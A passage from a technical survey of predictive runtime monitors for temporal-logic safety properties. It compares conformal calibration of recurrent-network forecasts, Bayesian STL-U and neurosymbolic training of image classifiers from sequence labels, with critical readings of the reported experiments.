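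This reasoning does not depend on the quality of the forecasts. An Elman network, an LSTM and a rule that repeats the last value would all get a valid margin, but a poor predictor gets a wider one and leaves the monitor undecided more often. The size of C at a fixed error rate would therefore be a fair way to compare recurrent networks as forecasters. Lindemann and colleagues trained only LSTMs, so they did not make this comparison.

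The rule above can support "satisfied" but not "violated", because it limits only over-optimistic errors. Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi (2022), in *Conformal Quantitative Predictive Monitoring of STL Requirements for Stochastic Processes*, calibrate for errors in both directions. Their monitor outputs an interval for the robustness, and its position relative to zero corresponds to one of the usual three verdicts. The formula will probably hold if the interval is above zero, will probably fail if it is below zero, and is undecided if it contains zero.

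### What the guarantee covers

The error is guaranteed to stay within the margin on at least 95 percent of runs, averaged over everything the agent might do. This guarantee does not apply to each run separately. Suppose 900 of 1,000 runs cross open floor and 100 pass through a crowd. The margin could hold on all 900 open-floor runs and fail on 50 of the crowd runs, and the overall failure rate would still be 5 percent. An operator who sees the robot enter the crowd therefore cannot assume that the verdict is 95 percent reliable there.

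The guarantee also limits false "satisfied" verdicts as a share of all runs, but the share of violations that the monitor misses matters most for safety. The monitor gives a false "satisfied" only if the forecast exceeds C and the formula then fails, which requires an error greater than C. Errors that large occur on at most 5 percent of all runs, so false "satisfied" verdicts do too. But if only 50 of 1,000 runs contain a violation, the monitor could report "satisfied" on all 50 and stay within the limit. When violations are rare, a developer has to choose a much smaller δ or calibrate differently.

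One alternative is to calibrate only on runs that ended in a violation. With 99 such runs, the monitor would report "satisfied" only if the predicted robustness exceeded the 95th smallest value predicted for those runs. It would then miss at most 5 percent of violations on average. However, this bound requires at least 19 violating runs, which may be expensive or dangerous to collect outside a simulator. Lindemann and colleagues mention an earlier monitor with a guarantee on its rate of missed violations.

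Lindemann and colleagues point out that the 95 percent is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Some sets happen to contain unusually small errors, which makes the margin too narrow. The true share of errors within the margin has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points across sets of 99 runs and about 0.3 points across sets of 5,680 runs.

Finally, the guarantee covers only one verdict per run, given at a time fixed in advance, whereas a real monitor gives a new verdict at every step. With 20 verdicts per run, each wrong on 5 percent of runs, every run could in the worst case contain a wrong one. Scoring each calibration run by its largest error at any time extends the guarantee to every verdict in the run, but widens the margin. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön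 and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two guarantees for a monitor that works from camera images and needs only one calibration for a whole family of formulas.

### One margin for the formula or one for each step

Lindemann and colleagues call the calculation above the direct method, because it calibrates the robustness itself. Their indirect method calibrates a separate error margin for the predicted state at each future step, takes the worst state within each margin, and evaluates the formula on those states.

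Suppose the margins for the robot's distance are 0.1, 0.25 and 0.6 metres for one, two and three steps ahead.

| Steps ahead | Predicted distance (m) | Error margin (m) | Worst case (m) | Worst case minus 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

The lower bound on the robustness is −0.3, compared with 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1 under the direct method. The indirect bound is looser, but the table shows that the possible violation lies three steps ahead. For a formula with several predicates, it would also show which one is at risk. This could help a planner decide whether to brake or steer. The margins also remain valid when the formula changes, whereas the direct method needs a new calculation on the stored calibration runs. Neither method requires retraining the LSTM.

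The indirect method needs far more calibration data because all the margins must hold at the same time. Lindemann and colleagues ensure this by dividing the allowed error by the number of predicted steps. With 200 steps and a 5 percent total, each step's margin may fail on only 0.025 percent of runs. A finite margin then requires at least 3,999 calibration runs, compared with 19 for the direct method.

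*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023), a later paper by some of the same researchers, removes most of this disadvantage. Its method divides the error at each step by the largest error at that step in a separate set of runs, and keeps only the largest ratio in each run. Each run then has a single score, so there is no need to divide the allowed error, and 19 calibration runs are again enough. In the paper's tests, the bounds were tighter than those of the original indirect method but looser than those of the direct one.

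### Tests on an aircraft and two learned drivers

In their first case study, Lindemann and colleagues use a simulated F-16 fighter that manoeuvres to avoid hitting the ground. The property requires its altitude to stay at or above 750 metres for the next 200 steps (two seconds). They trained an LSTM with two layers of 50 units on 1,520 runs, using only past altitudes as input, and calibrated it on 5,680 more. The aircraft follows a hand-designed controller, so this case tests the forecasting but not how well the method monitors a learned policy.

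The second case study does use learned policies. Two neural-network controllers steer a car through a long left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. One learned by imitating an expert. The other uses a control barrier function, also learned from expert demonstrations, which marks out a safe region and restricts the steering to keep the car inside it. Random noise disturbs the controls. For each controller, the researchers used 700 runs for training, 200 for calibration and 100 for testing.

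They checked two properties. The first is that after 10 seconds of driving, the car stays within 2.25 metres of the lane centre. The second is that whenever the car is 1.25 metres or more from the centre, it returns within 5 seconds and then stays within 1.25 metres for another 5 seconds. The table gives the results of the direct method with a 5 percent allowed error.

| System | Property | Test runs with the error within the margin | Test runs without a false "satisfied" |
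|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 | Altitude | 96 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Car, imitation | Stay in lane | 95 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Car, barrier function | Stay in lane | 95 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Car, imitation | Return to centre | 98 of 100 | 99 of 100 |
| Car, barrier function | Return to centre | 92 of 100 | 98 of 100 |

These numbers are consistent with the theory, since the lowest, 92, is within the variation expected from 100 test runs and 200 calibration runs. For the lane limit, the margin was smaller for the barrier-function controller, perhaps because that car stays closer to the centre and is easier to predict. The same monitoring method is therefore more decisive when the agent is more regular.

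Runs on which the monitor gave no verdict count as successes in the last column, so that column means little without the share of safe runs on which the monitor output "satisfied".

The indirect method also produced no false "satisfied" on the aircraft, and its bounds were visibly looser because of how p is calculated. With 5,680 calibration runs and 0.025 percent allowed error per step, p = 5,680, so the margin at every step is the largest error in the calibration set, and a single unusual run can determine it. The researchers did not apply the indirect method to the cars because they had too few runs. With 200 calibration runs and 5 percent total allowed error, it can handle at most 10 predicted steps.

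### When the policy or the environment changes

The main objection to this approach is that a deployed agent rarely behaves exactly as it did during calibration. Developers retrain the policy, move it from a simulator to a real robot, or put it in a building with more people. The forecast errors may then be larger, and the argument about ranks no longer applies because the new run does not come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. The monitor can also cause such a change. If its alarms trigger a recovery manoeuvre, the rest of the run may contain situations that never arose in calibration runs without interventions.

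Zhao and colleagues address this by assuming a known limit ε on the size of the change. For total variation distance, a common measure, ε is the most that any event's probability can differ between the old and new conditions. If the margin fails on at most 3 percent of runs under the old conditions and ε is 2 percent, it fails on at most 5 percent under the new ones. The developer therefore uses δ − ε in place of δ. With 99 calibration runs, the margin becomes the 97th smallest error instead of the 95th. If ε is as large as δ, no margin is large enough and the monitor can never report "satisfied".

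Zhao and colleagues first tested the method on an artificial example, made by adding random noise to one recorded F-16 flight. The noise had a standard deviation of 3 feet in calibration and 3.5 feet in testing. They estimated ε as 0.142 and aimed for the bound on robustness to hold on 80 percent of test runs, a target known as 80 percent coverage. Over 50 repetitions, the direct method reached this target only with the correction. The indirect methods reached it even without the correction, because their bounds were loose enough to hold despite the extra noise.

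The second test used a simulated robot arm that picks up a box, shows it to a human inspector and puts it down at a target. The arm must move the box slowly while it is near the inspector. Between calibration and testing, the range for each horizontal coordinate of the box's starting position shifted by only one centimetre, from 0.40–0.60 metres to 0.41–0.61 metres. The estimated ε for the direct method was 0.051, which was acceptable because Zhao and colleagues allowed a 20 percent error rate. At the earlier paper's 5 percent rate, this shift would have made the margin infinite.

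The experiment also excluded every run in which the arm failed to place the box, although failed grasps are among the events an operator would most want to predict.

Choosing ε is a harder problem. Zhao and colleagues estimated it by comparing 800 runs from the old conditions with 800 from the new ones, but they did this to check the theory and suggest treating ε as a tuning parameter in practice. A developer who has 800 runs from the new conditions does not need the correction, since 19 of them are enough to recalibrate the monitor. Without such runs, the developer has to guess ε, and the guarantee depends on that guess. The correction is therefore most useful as a precaution before deployment, until the agent has produced enough new runs to recalibrate. Recalibrating after a policy update takes fairly little work because the LSTM can stay the same, although the margin may grow if the LSTM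 now predicts poorly.

### Several possible futures

An LSTM that predicts one future predicts poorly when an agent may do quite different things. If a car at a junction turns left half the time and right half the time, the forecast with the smallest average squared error lies between the two routes. The car never drives close to that path, so the calibration errors are large, and the resulting margin may cover everything from a safe turn to a serious violation.

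Cairoli, Bortolussi and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Predictive Monitoring for Multi-Modal Scenarios*, replace the LSTM with a diffusion model, a network that generates sample trajectories by gradually removing noise from random numbers. Their method, GenQPM, generates many possible futures from the current state and sorts them into modes such as "left", "straight on" and "right". It computes and calibrates a separate robustness interval for each mode. The operator learns, for example, that a right turn would violate the rules while the other two routes would be safe.

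They trained the model on 3,000 trajectories per case study and aimed for 90 percent coverage within each mode. The baseline used the same generated futures but a single interval for all modes. The table compares the average width of that interval with the total width of the per-mode intervals.

| Property | One interval | Separate intervals | Coverage in each mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| A signal settles at its highest stable level | 23.20 | 10.80 | 89.9 to 90.5% |
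| A car does not turn right | 15.37 | 7.42 | 95.3 to 99.7% |
| A car keeps clear of another car | 10.02 | 11.86 | 86.6 to 93.9% |
| A car obeys both rules and keeps clear of a pedestrian | 15.03 | 8.46 | 92.6 to 97.3% |
| A robot avoids obstacles in a room | 1.09 | infinite | 86.2 to 90.3% |

Separate intervals were about half as wide when the modes led to clearly different outcomes. For the rule against turning right, GenQPM always identified the right turn as the unsafe mode. For the rule about keeping clear of the other car, all the modes were safe, and separating them increased the total width by 18 percent. In the room with obstacles, the robot rarely took two of its four routes, so those routes had too little calibration data and some of the intervals became infinite, as they do for the LSTM monitor with fewer than 19 runs.

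Cairoli and colleagues write that coverage always met the target in each mode, but it was below 90 percent in five of the sixteen, with a low of 86.2. Chance may explain the shortfalls, because the test used only 200 starting states per case. The intervals are also conditional on the mode, so they indicate how safe each choice would be but not which one the agent will make. The trajectories came from a path planner, so the method has not yet been shown to separate the modes of a learned policy, which may be less distinct.

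### How much does calibration improve the verdicts?

These results confirm that the margins are valid, but they do not show that a calibrated monitor gives better verdicts than a plain LSTM whose forecasts go straight to the evaluator. Lindemann and colleagues report no such baseline, although they could have tested one just by setting C to zero. As long as C is positive, the uncalibrated monitor reports "satisfied" on every run where the calibrated one does, and on some others. It therefore abstains less but gives at least as many false "satisfied" verdicts, and their experiments do not show how many more. Zhao and colleagues compare only calibrated monitors with each other, and the baseline in the 2025 paper is also calibrated.

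The 2022 paper by Cairoli, Paoletti and Bortolussi does compare a predictor before and after calibration, but the predictor is a small feedforward network rather than a recurrent one. It takes the current state and directly predicts a low and a high quantile of the robustness, so the robustness should rarely fall outside the interval between them. Calibration then widens or narrows every interval by the same amount. Because the predicted interval depends on the state, it can be narrow in predictable situations and wide in others, whereas the direct method uses a constant C. However, a new formula requires a new network unless it only joins existing formulas with "and" or "or".

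The table shows results for a simulated controller that delivers an anaesthetic. The first property is that the drug levels always stay in a safe range, and the second is that one level eventually falls below another.

| Property | Calibrated | Correct verdicts | Uncertain | Wrong | Coverage | Interval width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the safe range | no | 83.0% | 14.5% | 2.5% | 87.86% | 0.1342 |
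| Always in the safe range | yes | 83.0% | 14.5% | 2.5% | 87.98% | 0.1349 |
| Eventually below | no | 95.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 89.92% | 0.4333 |
| Eventually below | yes | 95.5% | 3.5% | 1.0% | 91.28% | 0.4495 |

Calibration changed the coverage slightly but did not change the shares of correct, uncertain and wrong verdicts, because the network's quantiles were already close to correct. The table shows that a guarantee does not necessarily make a monitor more accurate. All of the wrong verdicts were of the dangerous type, in which the monitor reported "safe" for an unsafe state. The monitor's intervals were also more than twice as wide as the range of robustness values that simulation showed to be necessary, and calibration cannot correct that without a better predictor. Calibration should change the verdicts more for an LSTM that predicts a single future, which has no interval before calibration.

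### Bayesian recurrent networks and STL-U

An older design obtains the uncertainty from the recurrent network. Ma, Stankovic and colleagues (2020), in *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems*, motivate this design with an example from city data. Of the 10-hour air-quality records from one location, 2,807 satisfied "the pollution index is always below 50". Raising the limit to 51 increased the number to 2,895. A forecast that is off by one unit can therefore reverse the verdict on a fair number of records.

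Ma and colleagues use dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network. Developers normally apply it only during training, but here it stays on during prediction, so each pass through the network gives a somewhat different forecast. Many passes together give a mean and a variance for every future step, which define a band of possible futures. This approximates a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values.

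STL-U (signal temporal logic with uncertainty) evaluates formulas on this band. The band strongly satisfies a predicate if every value inside it does, and weakly satisfies it if at least one value does. "Always", "eventually" and the other operators then combine these results in the usual way. The verdict is "satisfied" if the formula holds strongly, "unknown" if it holds only weakly, and "violated" if it does not hold even weakly. If the user does not specify a confidence level, the monitor can compute the range of levels at which the formula holds strongly or weakly.

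The width of the band depends on the dropout rate, which has no obviously correct value. Ma and colleagues chose the rate that made verdicts on the predicted bands agree best with verdicts on the true sequences. Using an LSTM throughout, they compared this approach with six baselines that chose the rate by the usual measures of prediction quality. They scored each by F1, which combines precision and recall in one number between 0 and 1. On air quality, their two criteria scored 0.81 and 0.76, and the best baseline scored 0.65. On traffic volume, their criteria scored 0.67 and 0.68, and the best baseline scored 0.51. Three baselines scored below 0.2 on traffic, even though their bands contained the true values often enough to do well on the accuracy measure used to tune them. A developer who looks only at forecasting accuracy can therefore end up with a poor monitor. When Ma and colleagues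 repeated the test with a plain recurrent network, it performed about as well as the LSTM under their criteria.

They also compared the Bayesian LSTM and STL-U with an ordinary LSTM and an ordinary STL monitor, a comparison missing from the work on conformal prediction. In a simulated New York, ten automated services requested actions such as redirecting traffic, and a control centre rejected actions that the monitor expected to violate one of 390 requirements. Over 30 simulated days, the ordinary version detected 267 violations and the STL-U version detected 189, 29 percent fewer. The average air quality index, where lower is better, was 57 with the ordinary version and 43 with STL-U. Emergency vehicles waited 14 seconds with the ordinary version and 10 seconds with STL-U.

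The improvement in the city's conditions is fairly good evidence that the STL-U monitor led to better decisions. The violation counts are harder to interpret because each monitor influenced what happened next, so the two monitors faced different situations. Ma and colleagues attribute the decrease to fewer false alarms, but separating false alarms from prevented violations would require running both monitors on the same recorded days. The experiment also monitored a city's services rather than an agent with a learned policy.

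STL-U gives no guarantee comparable to that of conformal prediction. The half-width of its band is proportional to σ/√N, where σ is the spread of the forecasts and N is the number of passes through the network, so the band reflects uncertainty about the average forecast. With 100 passes, it is a tenth as wide as a band based on σ itself, and more passes would narrow it further without making the future more predictable. A "95 percent" band therefore need not contain the true value 95 percent of the time. Tuning the dropout rate can partly compensate for this, and adding a conformal margin would correct it if new data come from the same conditions as the calibration data.

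### SMARLA: predicting unsafe episodes without a formula

Zolfagharian and colleagues (2023) designed SMARLA specifically for agents trained by deep reinforcement learning. The developer labels complete episodes as safe or unsafe. From these, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, learns to estimate how likely an episode in progress is to become unsafe. SMARLA uses neither a temporal formula nor a forecast of future states. To keep the learning problem manageable, it groups similar agent states before training the forest.

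This is simpler than forecasting every state, and it suits a hazard that is easy to recognise but hard to express as a formula. But whenever the definition of "unsafe" changes, the developer has to relabel the episodes and train a new forest, while the LSTM monitor needs only a new calibration. A random forest also has no memory, so its input features must supply any information about the order of events. If those features recorded only which groups of states had occurred, the forest could not distinguish a hazard before the goal from one after it, and the verdict on "safe until goal" depends on that order.

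SMARLA has no temporal formula, so its results include no comparison with an uncalibrated recurrent network on a temporal property. A useful test would train one LSTM on the same labelled episodes and use a second LSTM with a calibrated margin to forecast the same agent's states. It would then compare how many violations each monitor misses at the same false-alarm rate.

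## Monitors that must learn their propositions from images

A robot that carries only a camera has no sensor that reports "at the goal". The engineer knows the formula "safe until goal" and its automaton exactly, but the automaton needs the truth values of "safe" and "goal" at every step, and the camera supplies only an image. One solution is to label thousands of images by hand as "safe" or "unsafe" and "goal" or "not goal", and train an ordinary image classifier on them. Several recent methods use labels that take much less work to produce. Each training example is a sequence of images with one label, which records whether the formula held, and the methods use the formula to infer what the individual images show.

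### One label for a whole sequence

Researchers call this task symbol grounding, because it connects the symbols in a formula to raw data. *Time to Reason* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a factory where the rule is "do not package until inspection has been completed". Each image shows cutting, welding, inspecting or packaging, but only the sequence has a label, not the individual images. If a sequence breaks the rule and the classifier mistakes the packaging image for welding, the formula evaluates to true. This contradicts the sequence's label, and training adjusts the classifier to reduce the contradiction. The formulas are in LTLf because every training sequence is complete.

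Sequence labels do not always determine what the images mean. In *LTLZinc*, Lorello, Manginas and colleagues (2025) give an example in which the label records whether two handwritten digits, each 0 or 1, differ. A classifier that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 gets all the labels right. Researchers call this kind of consistent misreading a reasoning shortcut. Reasoning shortcuts can also occur with temporal formulas. If the formula is "eventually in the kitchen, and eventually in the office", a classifier that swaps the two rooms still gives the right verdict on every run. The mistake appears only when an engineer reuses the classifier for a new formula, such as "kitchen before office".

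LTLZinc generates benchmark tasks of this kind by combining an LTLf formula with constraints between images. It includes six ready-made sequence tasks that use handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). According to Andreoni and colleagues, its training procedure also uses labels for the images, the constraints and the automaton's next state, and begins by training on image labels alone. Success on LTLZinc is therefore weak evidence that sequence labels alone are enough for training. For their own comparison, Andreoni and colleagues kept the general set-up but removed the constraints and all labels except the sequence label.

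### The automaton as a layer of the network

Training requires a verdict that changes smoothly with the classifier's outputs, but an ordinary automaton jumps from one state to another. *NeSyA* (Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) instead keeps a probability for each state. The classifier's probabilities for the propositions determine the probability of each transition, and the resulting transition matrix updates the state probabilities.

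For "safe until goal", suppose the classifier gives "safe" a probability of 0.9 and "goal" 0.2 for the first image, then 0.6 and 0.7 for the second. The three-state automaton from the first section stays in "undecided" only if "safe" holds and "goal" does not. The table shows the "undecided" row of the transition matrix for each image, assuming the two propositions are independent.

| Image | Undecided to undecided | Undecided to satisfied | Undecided to violated |
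|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 |

The other two rows never change, because both firm verdicts are final. The automaton starts in "undecided" with probability 1, so after the first image the probabilities are 0.72 for "undecided", 0.2 for "satisfied" and 0.08 for "violated". After the second image they are:

- undecided: 0.72 × 0.18 = 0.13
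- satisfied: 0.2 + 0.72 × 0.7 = 0.70
- violated: 0.08 + 0.72 × 0.12 = 0.17

If the sequence ends here and its label is "satisfied", training tries to raise the 0.70. Increasing "goal" for the second image by 0.01 adds 0.0072. The same increase adds 0.0056 when made to "safe" for the first image and 0.0037 when made to "goal" for the first image. Increasing "safe" for the second image adds nothing, because a sequence that ends without reaching the goal fails whether or not its last step was safe. Training can therefore use the single label to correct each output according to how much the verdict depended on it.

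More complicated automata have logical formulas on their transitions. In an example from NeSyA, a driver who is tired or faces a blocked road must not be going fast at the next step. One transition requires "not fast, and (tired or blocked)". If the probabilities are 0.6 for "fast", 0.8 for "tired" and 0.3 for "blocked", the transition's probability is 0.4 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.344. NeSyA compiles each formula into a small arithmetic circuit before training to avoid listing every combination of truth values at every step.

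Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026), in *DeepDFA*, use one symbol for each combination of truth values instead. "Safe until goal" needs four symbols, and symbol j has its own transition matrix Tⱼ, filled with zeros and ones. If sⱼ(t) is the probability of symbol j in image t, the state probabilities q are updated by

q(t) = Σⱼ sⱼ(t) · q(t−1) · Tⱼ

This is a recurrent layer in which q is the hidden state and the automaton supplies the weights. Training leaves these weights fixed and adjusts only the classifier.

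Small uncertainties accumulate in a layer like this. Suppose a robot stays safe for 200 images without reaching the goal, and the classifier gives "safe" a probability of 0.99 and "goal" a probability of 0 each time. The probability of "undecided" shrinks by 1 percent at every step, so by the end the layer assigns a probability of 87 percent to "violated". This calculation treats the uncertainties about successive images as independent, which is unrealistic when a camera keeps filming the same scene. Hard decisions don't avoid the problem, because a classifier that independently misreads one safe image in 100 raises a false alarm on 87 percent of such runs.

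### Evaluating the formula without an automaton

Direct evaluation avoids building the automaton, whose size in the worst case grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. This approach uses fuzzy logic, which gives each proposition a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "and" and "or" with arithmetic. As in formula progression, the value of "until" at one step depends on its value at the next, so the calculation can start at the last image and work backwards.

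The table shows three of several ways to define the arithmetic, applied to the same two images. At the second image, the value is that of "goal", 0.7, because no image follows. At the first image, it is "0.2 or (0.9 and 0.7)", where 0.7 is the value at the second image.

| Rules | x and y | x or y | "Safe until goal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | smaller of x and y | larger of x and y | 0.7 |
| Product | xy | x + y − xy | 0.704 |
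| Łukasiewicz | x + y − 1, but at least 0 | x + y, but at most 1 | 0.8 |

The Gödel rules are the same minimum and maximum that define robustness in STL. The product rules give exactly the automaton's probability here, but they don't always. On a finite trace, "always eventually goal" means that the last step is at the goal. If two images each have a 0.5 probability of "goal", the correct probability is therefore 0.5. The product rules give 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 because they treat repeated values as independent, as does the gate network of Matheu and colleagues.

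The choice of rules matters much more for training than these small differences suggest. Under the Gödel rules, the 0.7 in the example comes entirely from "goal" in the second image, so a label corrects only that output. The product rules correct the outputs for both images. Under the Łukasiewicz rules, "always safe" over ten images gives no correction unless the average truth value of "safe" is above 0.9, which is rare early in training. Andreoni and colleagues tested all three sets of rules with images from eight classes. Classifiers trained with the product rules identified 89.2 percent of images correctly on average, compared with 37.6 percent for Łukasiewicz and 19.9 percent for Gödel.

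The first version of this approach used the Gödel rules. *T-ILR* (Andreoni, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) compared it with a fuzzy automaton by Umili, Capobianco and De Giacomo, the predecessor of DeepDFA. Across 20 formulas, when exactly one proposition was true at each step, T-ILR classified 87.9 percent of images correctly and the automaton 84.1 percent. When several could be true at once, the figures were 83.7 and 76.8 percent. The lead was larger on longer sequences. With two propositions and up to 20 images, T-ILR reached 99.8 percent in 1.4 minutes of training, and the automaton reached 69.6 percent in 9.9 minutes.

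Most of this lead disappeared when the automaton was trained with a better loss function. The original loss used fuzzy operators to combine the accepting states. A later version of the automaton, from the LTLZinc code, uses the standard cross-entropy loss and rescales the state values at each step. In the 2026 comparison, with eight classes of digits, the original automaton classified 22.0 percent of images correctly, T-ILR 22.8 percent and the later automaton 91.5 percent. Andreoni and colleagues attribute most of the automaton's improvement to the loss.

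The same problem affects a result in the NeSyA paper. On its hardest synthetic driving task, with 30 images per sequence, NeSyA classified 97 percent of sequences correctly and the fuzzy automaton 50 percent, no better than guessing. Manginas and colleagues conclude that probabilities are more robust than fuzzy logic. But they used the original fuzzy automaton with minimal changes, so the gap may mostly reflect that automaton's loss function.

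### The August 2026 comparison

Andreoni and colleagues then compared five methods that use the same image classifier: direct evaluation under the product rules, the improved fuzzy automaton, NeSyA, and two networks that have no formula, a GRU and a Transformer encoder. The Transformer encoder processes all the steps together using attention instead of a recurrent state. Each network replaces the logic module, so it receives the classifier's outputs for every image and must predict the sequence's label.

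Each step shows three images side by side, and each image belongs to one of two to eight classes. The formulas join up to four rules from Declare, a language for describing business processes. Examples are "whenever A occurs, B must eventually follow" and "B cannot occur before A". For every task the researchers generated 1,000 sequences, trained on 800 and tested on 200, and repeated this ten times. The table gives the results for digit sequences of 2 to 10 steps with the first of two sets of formulas.

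| Method | Sequences, 2 classes | Images, 2 classes | Sequences, 8 classes | Images, 8 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluation | 99.8% | 99.9% | 96.7% | 92.7% |
| Fuzzy automaton | 99.8% | 99.9% | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| NeSyA | 99.8% | 99.9% | 95.5% | 88.4% |
| GRU | 99.5% | 65.8% | 82.5% | 15.5% |
| Transformer | 99.3% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 18.4% |

With two classes, the GRU and the Transformer were almost as good as the others at classifying whole sequences but far worse at classifying images. With eight classes, their image accuracy was only slightly better than the 12.5 percent expected from random guessing. Their sequence accuracy was still fairly high, probably in large part because one sequence label was more common than the other. Direct evaluation under the Gödel rules also classified 82.8 percent of these sequences correctly, even though its image classifier was right on only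 22.8 percent of images. The share of the more common label would have been a useful baseline.

A second test used longer sequences and formulas chosen to keep the labels as balanced as possible. The next table shows its results for eight classes, listing accuracy on sequences first and on images second.

| Method | 20 steps | 60 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct evaluation | 95.3% / 95.8% | 94.7% / 95.6% | 94.7% / 95.6% |
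| Fuzzy automaton | 94.0% / 95.3% | 92.2% / 94.7% | 86.3% / 92.2% |
| NeSyA | 95.5% / 95.8% | 94.1% / 95.4% | 92.9% / 95.0% |
| GRU | 54.0% / 16.1% | 53.7% / 16.7% | 56.4% / 17.2% |
| Transformer | 63.2% / 21.4% | 61.7% / 21.2% | 53.0% / 19.2% |

Andreoni and colleagues report that both automaton methods fall behind direct evaluation from length 60 onward. The fuzzy automaton clearly does, losing more than eight points on sequences by length 200, but NeSyA's deficit is small. On images, it never exceeded 0.8 points, and NeSyA tied with direct evaluation at length 100. On sequences, the deficit was 1.8 points at length 200, or fewer than four of the 200 test sequences. With four classes and a simpler formula, all three methods were within 0.2 points of each other on images at every length.

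The cause of the gap is unknown. Andreoni and colleagues suggest comparing the corrections that each method sends back to the classifier. Training time may have contributed to the gap. They limited every method to 30 passes through the data so that the slowest could finish, and a method that learns more slowly might have caught up with more training.

The image scores in the longest test are probably also somewhat inflated for every method. All the images came from the 60,000 in the MNIST training set, but 1,000 sequences of 200 steps, with three images per step, require 600,000. Nearly every test image must therefore also have appeared in training.

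Direct evaluation has a much clearer advantage in speed. At 200 steps with eight classes, its logic module took 1.6 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 23.8 seconds for the fuzzy automaton and 32.6 for NeSyA. With four classes it took 0.008 seconds, compared with 3.7 and 5.9, partly because it can compute "always" and "eventually" for all steps at once, whereas "until" requires a loop.

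Direct evaluation is awkward on a running robot, however, because it starts from the last image, so every new image requires recalculating the whole run. An automaton only has to update its current state. An engineer can train the classifier with direct evaluation and then connect it to the automaton for monitoring, since training changes only the classifier.

The formulas in the long test also tolerate many classification errors. At 200 steps, direct evaluation's classifier misclassified about 26 of the 600 images in each sequence, yet the verdict was right on 94.7 percent of sequences. A rule such as "B cannot occur before A" depends mainly on when A or B first occurs, so most errors come too late to matter. "Always safe" is much stricter, because one misclassified image anywhere in the run can cause a false alarm.

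### What the baselines were missing

Andreoni and colleagues conclude that this task requires building the temporal logic into the model. For naming images, this is true almost by definition, because only the formula connects the classifier's third output, for example, to the digit 3. The GRU never receives the formula, so it works equally well if that output consistently responds to the digit 5. A classifier that separated the classes perfectly but assigned their names at random would score, on average, 50 percent with two classes, 25 with four, 16.7 with six and 12.5 with eight. The GRU's scores in the first test were a little higher, at 65.8, 34.5, 20.5 and 15.5 percent.

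Low image accuracy therefore doesn't show that the GRU failed to distinguish the images. With two classes it almost certainly did distinguish them, because it could hardly have labelled 99.5 percent of the sequences correctly otherwise. Matching each output to the class it responds to most before measuring accuracy would give a fairer score.

The sequence scores are better evidence of a real failure. With eight classes and balanced labels, the GRU was right on only 54 to 56 percent of sequences at the lengths in the table, so it had learned almost nothing. But it had to learn both the image classes and the formula from 800 labelled sequences, while the other methods were given the formula. The Elman networks of Pert and colleagues, which had the exact symbols and far more training data, learned nearly every formula. The lack of data and of a given formula is enough to explain the GRU's result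 without assuming a weakness specific to recurrent networks.

DeepDFA is itself a recurrent layer, and it succeeds because its weights come from the automaton. A useful experiment would replace the logic module with a GRU trained on the same rule. An engineer who has the formula can generate any number of symbolic traces, label them with the automaton, and train the GRU on them. The GRU's weights could then be fixed while the image classifier learns from sequence labels. Since the GRU's training would already have covered the rule and the names of the symbols, any remaining gap from DeepDFA would be due to the GRU. It might still train the classifier poorly, because it would have been trained only on definite symbols and would now receive probabilities.

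### Recurrent baselines in the other papers

Umili and colleagues compared DeepDFA with an LSTM, a GRU and a Transformer on 20 Declare formulas, using images of zeros and ones. Each baseline had two layers of 24 units, which worked better than 64. The networks were trained on every trace of 1 to 5 steps and tested on traces of 10 and 15 steps. DeepDFA was more accurate on whole sequences than all three baselines, and slightly more accurate than NeSyA on the longer traces. Umili and colleagues report no accuracy for single images. They also kept only the best seven of ten runs for each method, judged by training accuracy, so a developer can't tell from the results how often training fails.

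The NeSyA and DeepDFA papers also use CAVIAR, a set of staged surveillance videos. At every frame, the monitor must decide whether two people are meeting, moving together or doing neither. The logic-based methods have an automaton that defines these events in terms of simpler activities, such as walking and standing close together, which their classifier must learn to recognise. The baselines are an LSTM with one layer of 128 units and a Transformer with four layers, each on top of a similar image network. All the methods train on an event label for every frame, which gives them much more information than one label per sequence.

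The table shows the average F1 score over the three events in the test videos for three learning rates (the step sizes used in training).

| Method | Rate 0.001 | Rate 0.0001 | Rate 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeSyA | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| DeepDFA | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Transformer | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

At its best rate, the Transformer came fairly close to the logic-based methods, although it has about ten times as many adjustable weights. The LSTM did much worse. At the middle rate it scored 0.84 on the training videos and 0.35 on the test videos, so it had mostly memorised the training set, which is not surprising with only eight videos.

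The labels favoured the logic-based methods. CAVIAR includes event labels from human annotators, but these differ from the automaton's output on when some events start and end. Manginas and colleagues therefore replaced them with labels generated by the same automaton that NeSyA uses. With a perfect classifier, NeSyA would score perfectly on these labels but still make mistakes on the human ones. The test set also had only three videos, and NeSyA's best score had a standard deviation of 0.20 across ten random seeds. The test is reasonable evidence that a correct rule helps when data are scarce, but it doesn't show what happens when the rule is slightly wrong.

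### Camera monitors with a guarantee

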